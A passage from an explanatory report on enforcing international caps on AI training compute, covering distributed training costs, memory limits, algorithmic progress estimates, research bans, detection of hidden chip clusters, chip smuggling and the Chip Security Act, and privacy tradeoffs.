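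Larger runs quickly become poor value. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would cost more than 120 times as much but only about triple the effective compute. After Rahman's adjustment for model size, even the $3.8 billion run has an effective compute of only about 4 per cent of Grok 4's, although he concludes that distributed training can match current frontier models. He thinks the adjustment is too harsh on models that are slightly too small, but the models in these runs would be far too small.

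The estimates for large runs are also uncertain. The experiments behind the main efficiency factors used at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, and Rahman extrapolates to as many as 250 times more copies. He also assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of tokens of good text. He expects the details to change, but not the finding that distributed runs can pass the legal thresholds.

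### Can a networking cap still work?

Ansari reports that Al Ramiah and colleagues call the usefulness of networking limits "increasingly questionable" because training now needs much less communication. Rahman's results suggest that their usefulness depends on how strict the limit is. At 10 Mb/s, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take more than 3,000 clusters and $2.8 billion, about 90 times the cost at 100 Mb/s. Scher and Thiergart's example is stricter still, with a limit of 1 Mb/s for a pod of 128 chips. One proposal for authorised pods would allow 1 GB/s, which is 80 times faster than the 100 Mb/s links Rahman assumed and would hardly hinder this kind of training.

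No networking cap would affect existing undeclared chips. Rahman rejects slowing everyone's internet connection instead, because the burden on the public would be extreme.

### What the memory limit adds

MIRI's original definition measured a cluster only by how fast it could calculate. Fifty A100s, which are older chips, count as slightly less than 16 H100s but can have 4,000 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, compared with 1,280 for the H100s. With more memory, each cluster can train a larger model, which avoids some of the losses in Rahman's simulator.

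In April 2026 MIRI therefore proposed that clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory should also have to register. An owner could then keep 16 of those A100s unmonitored instead of 50, or nine H200s instead of 16. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, which is half the limit.

At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, the new limit allows training a model with about 80 billion parameters. Rahman estimates that the memory limit lowers the maximum from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion, which implies 14 bytes per parameter. A developer who wanted a larger model would have to split it between clusters, as Avraham and colleagues did. The limit would constrain mixture-of-experts models most. One as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need the memory of 20 clusters for a single copy.

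MIRI's April summary estimated that the change would nearly double a violator's costs and require five times as many clusters. The full report kept the fivefold figure but estimated the extra cost at about 50 per cent for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

The memory limit mainly makes it harder to go well beyond MIRI's ceiling. It does nothing to protect the ceiling itself, because Rahman's cheapest way to reach 10^24 FLOP already uses two sets of 16 H100s, each with exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A model of 91 billion parameters is also about the best size for that much compute, so a violator would not need a bigger one. The limit counts only high-bandwidth memory, so a cluster could train a larger model by offloading to ordinary memory, though Rahman's cost estimates don't cover that option.

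### Staff, money and secrecy

MIRI replies that a secret network would be very hard to run. It would need tens of thousands of clusters, according to the April summary, and technicians would have to visit each one. Any technician might report the network, and inspectors who found one cluster might be able to trace the others.

This is a good argument about frontier-scale runs, because few organisations could spend $3.8 billion on chips unnoticed, and maintaining thousands of sites would take a large staff. It is much weaker for smaller runs. Rahman's table lists only 34 clusters for 10^25 FLOP, and even five times as many would be far fewer than tens of thousands. Two clusters costing $1.6 million in total would need only a handful of people.

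The answer also depends on whether a company or a state is cheating. Rahman expects whistleblower programmes to work well against companies but poorly against states, which can keep their staff from reaching foreign authorities. He rates both the memory limit and a register of chips as moderately effective against states.

Chips are the one thing a distributed run can't economise on. Rahman estimates that a 10^25 FLOP run costs about three times as much when the chips are spread out as when they are together. Kryś and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that export controls remain relevant, and the same reasoning applies to production quotas. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because many sites can now work as a single cluster.

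Tracking would have to be very thorough, though. The 34 clusters contain 544 chips, while Sevilla estimated that the world's supply at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 15.7 million H100s. Even the run of 10^26 FLOP would use only about half a per cent of that supply.

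## If training runs are capped, do AI capabilities stop growing?

Capabilities would keep growing even if nobody ever broke a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, because developers would learn to get more capability from the same compute and could do more of the work outside the training run. A cap would still slow growth considerably, since developers now improve their models partly by using more compute. How long it would hold back dangerous systems depends mostly on whether governments could also stop research into better training methods, which is harder to police than large clusters of chips.

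### How fast a fixed ceiling loosens

If the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling threefold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023, the time until a run of 10^24 FLOP can produce what took 10^26 FLOP at the start is

log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although it includes better training data. Some newer estimates put the pace much higher. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher of MIRI grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of ten benchmarks, then measured how quickly the smallest training run needed to reach each score shrank. The median was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

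Estimates at individual score levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. Scher expects the true figure to be about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that it lies between 2 and 200. One commenter took the spread across score levels as a sign that the method is unreliable. The commenter predicted a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year on Scher's measure, but thought the measure exaggerates progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks.

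The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold a year, with a range from 2 to 50. This includes post-training progress, which Ho and colleagues left out. The article calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and gives even the threefold estimate a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 64.

Scher's figure describes catch-up, meaning how fast developers can match, with little compute, a level of ability that somebody has already reached. One reason catch-up is fast is distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's ability and took 3 per cent of the compute. Under a cap, developers could use distillation to approach the large models that existed before it. Surpassing those models this way would be much harder, because nobody could train a larger model for them to imitate.

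### Gains that appear only at large scale

The threefold estimate comes from a period when training runs were growing rapidly, and some of the progress may have depended on that growth. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

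They then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the compute to reach one level of error and a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one, so its advantage grew with the size of the run. They extrapolated a 352-fold advantage at the amount of compute typical of notable models in 2023. Training smaller models on more text, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, added another 3.7-fold. With the smaller improvements, the total efficiency gain since 2012 was 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, compared with 22,000-fold in the earlier estimate.

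A one-off invention can look like steady progress while compute is growing. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer that switches to mixture-of-experts models, which they assume halves the compute needed, and then trains ever larger ones. The developer's efficiency rises 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but when measured against an ordinary Transformer it doubles once and then stays flat. A developer held at 10^24 FLOP would see only the single doubling. They conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

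Their evidence is thin at the scale of MIRI's ceiling. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated to runs of about 10^22 FLOP. They also ran no experiments on data. Patel and Han (2026) did in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, training models with publicly available methods and text collections from different years, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold and better methods cut it 3.7-fold.

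Together, the improvements amounted to a 1.57-fold gain per year. Patel and Han compared old and new methods at the same small scale, so progress doesn't depend entirely on larger training runs. Their estimate is probably too low for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which would allow runs 100,000 times as large as theirs and many of the gains they couldn't measure. They also left out post-training and synthetic data (training text written by models). But most of the data gains came from filtering the same web pages more carefully, and that can't go on indefinitely.

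The table shows what each rate would mean for a fixed ceiling. The last column uses the gap between 10^24 FLOP and 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, an unofficial estimate for the largest training runs of 2026.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to gain 100-fold | Time to gain 1,300-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small runs | 1.57-fold | 10 years | 16 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 6.2 years | 9.7 years |
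| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 4.2 years | 6.5 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 years | 3.1 years |
| Scher, expected catch-up | 20-fold | 1.5 years | 2.4 years |

Progress would probably be closer to the faster rates in the first years of a cap, while developers could still learn from older and larger models. Progress beyond those models would probably be slower.

### What researchers could invent under a cap

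A cap might also slow progress by limiting experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests this on 36 past innovations that developers used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett, who also helped draft MIRI's agreement, added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and recorded the combined speed of the chips.

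Barnett asked which of the experiments behind algorithmic innovations would have been possible under two kinds of compute cap. A FLOP cap limits the total operations a researcher can use in some period, for example 10^21 a month. A hardware cap limits the combined speed of the chips a researcher can own. Capping operations at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and so would capping hardware at eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

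Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a method of dividing a model's training state between chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

The Transformer paper's experiments took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Under MIRI's speed assumptions, 16 unmonitored H100s could repeat them in about 42 minutes. Either of Barnett's caps would therefore have easily allowed the development of the Transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues credit with most of the progress up to 2023. MIRI's ceiling is much looser than both caps because it limits each training run, not a researcher's total compute.

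Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers published, so he missed failed attempts and later tests on larger models. The larger tests may matter a great deal. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. An innovation could also look poor in small tests but be valuable in large ones, and researchers under a cap might never discover that.

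Barnett's method overstates the effect of a cap in another way, because researchers short of compute would use it more carefully and look for methods that need less. The method also gives every innovation equal weight, so losing half of them could mean losing much more or much less than half of the progress.

The compute used in these experiments has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation that needs significant compute will use 10^24 FLOP in 2028, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might then slow progress.

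### Compute outside the training run

A developer can also improve a model's results by using more compute for inference, for example by having the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and choose the best. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that increasing inference compute tenfold improves performance as much as increasing pre-training compute three to ten times. In the paper's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP by using 10,000 times more inference compute.

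Using more tokens per question would take relatively little compute if it were done only for a few important tasks. A model of 91 billion parameters, about the size that MIRI's ceiling allows, needs about 182 billion operations per token. Answering a question with 10 million tokens instead of 1,000 would take 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, or about two millionths of the model's training compute. Doing this for every question from millions of users would take an enormous amount of compute, so a cap would limit widespread use of such abilities more than it would limit a small group with one dangerous goal.

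According to Ord, the gains from more inference also often level off after inference has grown by a few factors of ten, and getting past that point takes substantial research. But companies have been raising the limit. OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. The gains are largest for problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming.

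Inference can also improve the next model. A developer can have a model write many proofs or programs, test them and train a new model on the best. Reinforcement learning works in a similar way. Ord describes how DeepMind's Go-playing system, AlphaGo Zero, turned this into a cycle:

- The model played against itself with the help of a search program, which consulted it thousands of times before each move and so chose better moves than the model could alone.
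- DeepMind trained the model to predict those better moves without the search.
- The improved model guided the next round of searches, which produced still better moves to learn from.

After 40 days, the model could play at a professional level without any search. When Ord wrote in October 2025, no company was known to have made such a cycle work for general language models, and he thought it might stall early. If it did work, a series of permitted training runs could produce a much more capable model than any single permitted run on ordinary text.

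A regulator can count some of this compute. Ord says the EU's AI Act counts inference during training toward its total, and Aguirre's proposed cap would include the compute used to make training data. A definition based on changes to a model's parameters, like the one in MIRI's draft, doesn't clearly cover text that a different model wrote months earlier. Inspectors would have to find out where the training data came from.

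Developers can also start from a model that is already over the ceiling. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took almost ten times as much compute as MIRI would allow for a new model. Under MIRI's separate limit on post-training, a developer could train it further with up to 10^23 FLOP, only about 1 per cent of what it took to make. But Epoch AI lists an estimate that a single new post-training technique usually improves a model as much as training it with 5 to 30 times the compute would. The post-training limit therefore works best if nobody is inventing such techniques.

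### Banning better methods

Scher and colleagues agree that a training cap isn't enough, so their draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. The ban would cover distributed training, more efficient AI chips and new ways to make them. It would prohibit funding, teaching and publishing such work as well as doing it. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

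They worry about sudden breakthroughs as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to almost two years of average progress. An approach unlike today's neural networks might need so little compute that the cap wouldn't affect it. They also point out that people learn from far less data than AI models do, which suggests much more efficient methods exist.

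The draft's whitelist of approved methods is meant to stop developers from using discoveries from banned research. MIRI says monitored runs could use algorithms that existed before the agreement, while anything newer would be evidence that somebody had broken the research ban. But inspectors would check only runs above 10^22 FLOP. They wouldn't see a new method used in a smaller run or on hidden chips.

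The technical body could also lower the thresholds as methods improved, but this would work for only a few years. If methods improved threefold each year, the limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to fall below two after two years to stay equally strict. Scher and colleagues say that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

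To enforce the ban, inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people do the most important work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

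The United States has restricted research before. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, even by someone outside government. The courts never settled whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine that planned to publish how the hydrogen bomb works. The United States also controlled cryptography as a weapon until 1996. Scher and colleagues propose offering researchers incentives as well, and cite a programme that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

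The research ban would still be harder to enforce than the cap. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs either a lot of chips or a lot of time, while half the innovations in Barnett's study needed no more than eight H100s. Inspectors can count chips, but to enforce the ban they would have to judge whether an experiment was improving a medical model or general-purpose AI. If Patel and Han are right that data has contributed more than methods, the ban would also have to cover work as ordinary as choosing which web pages to train on. MIRI says only that its agreement would limit such improvements "to some extent".

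An imperfect version of the ban could still be useful. Most researchers would probably obey the law, and those who broke it couldn't publish their results or recruit openly. If the ban cut annual progress from threefold to 1.3-fold, the 100-fold gain would take more than 17 years instead of four.

### AI systems that do the research

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI models are already speeding up the research that MIRI wants to ban. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to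 help from AI.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method of analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. It is also hard for outsiders to check because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The company said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models.

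If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress in the same way, the compute needed for a given ability would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold, and a training run of 10^24 FLOP would match one of 10^26 in about two years. But METR measured overall improvement at a company with ample compute for experiments, so the effect under a cap could be much smaller. Epoch AI leans towards thinking that a shortage of compute would prevent runaway acceleration in AI research, but doesn't rule out such acceleration.

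The bigger problem for MIRI's plan is enforcement. A small team using one of the models that MIRI's draft leaves in use could do work that once took many researchers, so tracking a few thousand experts would reveal less of the research under way. MIRI acknowledges that the research restrictions would be harder to verify if the ability to do AI research became widespread.

### How much delay a cap could buy

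Critics of compute thresholds have long pointed out that training compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. MIRI cites Sara Hooker, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, as saying that a smaller run with better data and algorithms often produces a more capable model than a larger one. It also cites Hooker as saying that nobody knows exactly how compute spent after pre-training affects ability, and that there is no settled way to count FLOP.

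Ord shares some of these doubts but doesn't think regulators should abandon thresholds. Large models benefit from extra inference too, so he expects that the most capable systems will still be those that use a lot of compute. Better algorithms also help larger training runs, not just smaller ones. If everybody obeyed a cap, new models would therefore keep improving, but the best of them would be well behind what developers could otherwise have built.

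Frontier training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, while algorithms have become three times as efficient each year. Together, these make training runs effectively 15 times as large each year. A cap would leave only the threefold gain from algorithms, which is about 40 per cent of the previous pace on a logarithmic scale. It would leave less if some of that gain depended on larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues argue.

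New models would also start far behind the best existing ones. At the threefold rate, they would take about six and a half years to match the largest models of 2026, or about three years at Epoch AI's tenfold rate. That could be enough time for governments to agree on safety rules or build better ways to monitor chips. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, and a cap would provide that only if the research ban also worked.

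## Can hidden chips be found without intrusive surveillance?

Governments can probably find any site with 10,000 or more AI chips from its electricity use and heat, without watching private individuals. Smaller clusters leave fewer traces, so finding them would take sales records, informants and searches of buildings. A lower cap would require more of these measures. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days but would need 32 years to reach the 10^27 FLOP cap that Aguirre proposes.

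### What gives a data centre away

According to MIRI, an H100 draws about as much power as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains that such a site needs large transmission lines, which almost always run above ground. Satellites can detect both the lines and the site's distinctive pattern of heat. Burying the lines is slow and expensive, and the digging would be visible too. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants use similar amounts of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter to make sure nobody has turned one into a data centre.

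An operator could also generate electricity on site. The website considers the Cheyenne Mountain Complex, an American military bunker whose diesel generators could probably power about 10,000 advanced chips. It estimates that the chips would need about one tanker truck of fuel every day. For H100s at 700 watts each, the electricity comes to

10,000 × 0.7 kW × 24 h = 168,000 kWh a day

A diesel generator produces about 4 kWh per litre, so 10,000 chips would need 42,000 litres a day, roughly what a large tanker carries. Cooling would add to that. A site with 200,000 chips would need 20 tankers a day, which would be hard to hide.

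These signs fade quickly as clusters get smaller. One tanker would keep 1,000 chips running for ten days. Sixteen chips draw about 11 kilowatts, as much as a home charger for an electric car.

Scher and colleagues rated how useful different methods would be to foreign inspectors checking that a state had declared all its clusters. In the table, "strong" means very useful and "weak" means somewhat useful but not reliable.

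| Method | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | strong | strong | weak | – | – |
| Electricity use | strong | strong | – | – | – |
| Inspections | strong | strong | strong | strong | weak |
| Sales records | strong | strong | strong | strong | strong |
| Whistleblowers | strong | strong | strong | strong | strong |
| Interviews | weak | weak | weak | weak | weak |

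The ratings are judgements rather than test results, and some look generous. Scher and colleagues rate sales records as a weak way for a government to find clusters of 100 chips or fewer on its own territory. Foreign inspectors might see only samples of those records, so the records seem unlikely to help them more.

The search would start with the largest sites. Scher and colleagues want clusters above 10,000 chips under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the rest within two years. These deadlines roughly match the time a cluster at the bottom of each range would need to reach the ceiling. Larger clusters in the same range could reach it sooner. A cluster of 99 chips, for example, would need about four months, but inspectors might not find it for two years.

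### Records, informants and surprise inspections

To find the smaller clusters, authorities would ask chipmakers, server manufacturers and distributors for several years of sales records and compare them with what owners have declared. They would also interview the technicians who build and cool data centres. Police could pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips. Governments could also pay owners to hand chips in, including broken ones that somebody might repair.

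MIRI's draft relies heavily on whistleblowers. It would protect people who reported hidden chips, along with their families, and override any confidentiality agreement that barred them from reporting. Members would have to offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues considered cash rewards but worried that these might look like paying citizens to betray their own countries. They expect some people in a secret project to come forward because they fear superintelligence themselves. That is plausible for a large project, but the staff of a 100-chip cluster might not think their work is dangerous.

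A state could request a challenge inspection of any site it suspected. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year, far too few to check every building that could hold 100 chips.

The agreement's governing council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Inspections are harder to block under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as their model. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes against it. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

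### What smugglers have got past

US export controls are the closest thing to a test, because they also depend on knowing where chips go. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a middle estimate of 140,000. After three years of controls, each of these estimates still spanned a factor of ten or more.

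Investigators have uncovered some of the trade. In March 2026 a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that the Justice Department charged three people that month with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China. That would be about 83,000 H100s at $30,000 each. US prosecutors are also investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought from Nvidia, helped smuggle Nvidia's products to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

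Tracing chips should be easier under a treaty that China had joined, because Chinese police would help. The Chinese government now has little reason to enforce American export controls. But a state that wanted a secret reserve of chips would have no reason to help find it.

Chips made in China are even harder for foreigners to count, since they don't appear in Nvidia's sales records. In June 2025, the US official in charge of export controls told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Each does arithmetic about four-fifths as fast as an H100, so that output would be equivalent to about 470,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has its own emerging supply chain, but still think monitoring production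 is feasible. Monitoring it would require inspectors inside Chinese factories.

### Chips that prove where they are

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would have the Commerce Department require a way to verify whether an exported advanced chip has gone to a forbidden destination. An early version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would accept periodic audits at the customer's site, certificates from American companies that control the chips, or location checks by "ping".

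In a ping check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away:

200 km/ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. The check works only if the chip is secure enough that nobody can copy the secret key that identifies it. It reveals only the chip's rough location, not what the chip is computing, so it intrudes very little on users.

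The Chip Security Act has broad support in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to WTFVote's *Chip Security Act*. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it that month, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", Newsroom America reported. In early December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills for the annual defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). By 9 December the House's final version of the defence bill included the Act, and The Business Times reported that Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days. The Senate had also voted unanimously in May for a separate whistleblower programme against chip smuggling, described in NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to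 Stop Smuggling* (2026).

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises the committee's version for giving the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that the audits would be "periodic" rather than random, because an owner who knows the date can prepare. The think tank CSIS notes in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* that the draft bill exempts consumer hardware. The bill also postpones more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down or making them report on their use, until after a feasibility study.

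The law would do only part of what a compute cap needs. It wouldn't locate chips that stay in the United States, chips made in China or chips that are already abroad and don't change hands. If a chip stopped answering pings, its last known owner would have to explain why, but investigators would still have to find the chip.

### Why chips are harder to control than uranium

MIRI uses nuclear inspections as the model for much of its agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities, and intelligence from member states has helped it uncover secret work in Iran and North Korea.

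David Schneider-Joseph, who worked with Ege Erdil on the physical limits of training runs and has advised the US government on chip export controls, thinks the comparison with uranium fails. He argues that large quantities of undepleted uranium have only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can make sure that it goes into power stations and ignore what people do with the power. An AI chip is a general-purpose technology with many legitimate uses, and the counterparts of electricity customers are all the people who run programs on it. Schneider-Joseph therefore thinks that strict control of chips would intrude on the privacy and freedom of people and companies throughout the economy.

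In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips keep records that would let inspectors check for large training runs without seeing private data. Schneider-Joseph had hoped for a technical solution and spent many months looking for a method that would identify or prevent only the excessively risky uses of chips while protecting the privacy of nearly everyone else. He concluded that there probably isn't one, and he knows of no real precedent for it in the history of computing.

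He also worries that a body controlling the world's compute could use its power to make authoritarian rule permanent. It would be powerful because its controls would be severe and because so much of the economy needs compute. He thinks the danger is greater when democracies are weakening. In his view, the result could be worse than extinction because it could involve vast suffering, and this risk is probably greater than the one the controls are meant to prevent. He still considers some export controls and customer checks justified.

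One reader went further, arguing that because nuclear controls failed to stop North Korea, a treaty on AI would need a global government strong enough to suppress any opposition. Schneider-Joseph agreed that this was at least the risk. But inspectors found signs of North Korea's hidden plutonium in the early 1990s, so other countries knew about the programme well before its first nuclear test in 2006 and still didn't stop it.

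### Checking the chips without reading the data

Schneider-Joseph's technical argument is weaker against a cap on training than against a ban on dangerous uses. An inspector enforcing a cap only has to decide whether a program is part of a large training run, not whether it is dangerous. Measurements of power, heat and the volume of traffic between groups of chips can help the inspector decide, and none of them requires access to what users write.

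Scher and colleagues would also have operators declare what their chips have done, and would rerun some of the work to check. To protect privacy, the operator could hand over a digital fingerprint of each job in advance. A sealed computer that both sides trusted could later repeat a random sample of the jobs and report only whether the results matched. Inspectors could then check the declaration without seeing the model or its users' data.

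This kind of verification is still at an early stage. It works only at sites that inspectors already know about, so it can't replace the search for hidden ones. If models became so capable that inspectors had to examine how people used them, the inspectors would face the problem that Schneider-Joseph couldn't solve.

### Regulating chips like medicines

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander defends Plan A's rules by comparing them to US rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database. Under Plan A, chip factories, large buyers and data centres would also have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Sites that train AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs.

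Alexander guesses that this would raise chip prices by a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30 per cent a year anyway. He estimates that chipmaking's regulatory burden would rise from about the 50th percentile of American industries to the 95th. He points out that the Trump administration's chip rules of January 2026 already require chipmakers to check who their customers are and to show that those customers check their own customers, and hardly anyone called that a surveillance state.

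Alexander concedes that the drug rules cause shortages and a lot of irritation for doctors and patients. Plan A would also ban the training of new open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, which he calls a real loss of freedom. To make up for this, the plan would require companies to publish their research, so that many of them could build comparable systems. He worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban without the publication requirement.

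The comparison with medicines fits chips that pass through registered factories and buyers better than it fits hidden chips, because regulators can tolerate some Xanax reaching the black market. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from AI depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. By Sevilla's estimate, 1 per cent of the world's supply at the end of 2025 would be 157,000 H100s, which could pass MIRI's ceiling in under two hours. Preventing leaks that small might take methods closer to those of the war on cocaine, which Alexander himself blames for no-knock raids and stop-and-frisk searches.

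### Which risk to accept

Scher and colleagues admit that parts of their agreement, including centralised chips, monitored training and the tracking of researchers, could help an authoritarian government. They suggest reducing this danger by sharing control among countries, defining the authorities' powers narrowly and making their work transparent. They also argue that few individuals own enough chips for the 16-chip limit to affect them. But governments would also try to monitor sales of anything above one H100-equivalent, to stop people from assembling an illegal cluster out of loose chips.

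Their main reply is that doing nothing carries a greater risk of tyranny. They expect that a private company would otherwise build superintelligence, and that perhaps one to ten people would control it. Alexander likewise argues that, by default, one company or government will win the AI race.

Much of this disagreement is about facts. Engineers could find out whether privacy-preserving checks work by trying them in real data centres with people paid to defeat them. Knowing how much compute a dangerous system needs would also narrow the disagreement. If it takes tens of thousands of chips, power lines and heat will expose most violations. If better algorithms reduce that to a few gaming cards, enforcement would have to extend to private homes. Whether an uncontrolled race would concentrate power more than a chip authority would is also a factual question, but nobody can test it in advance.

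Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable and would accept some risk of authoritarian abuse to reduce it. Schneider-Joseph thinks some authoritarian futures would be worse than extinction, so he could agree with them on every probability and still reject their plan. His objection is strongest against finding clusters of 16 to 100 chips, which would depend most on informants and searches. It is much weaker against a register of large data centres, which mostly belong to companies and have power lines visible in public satellite images.
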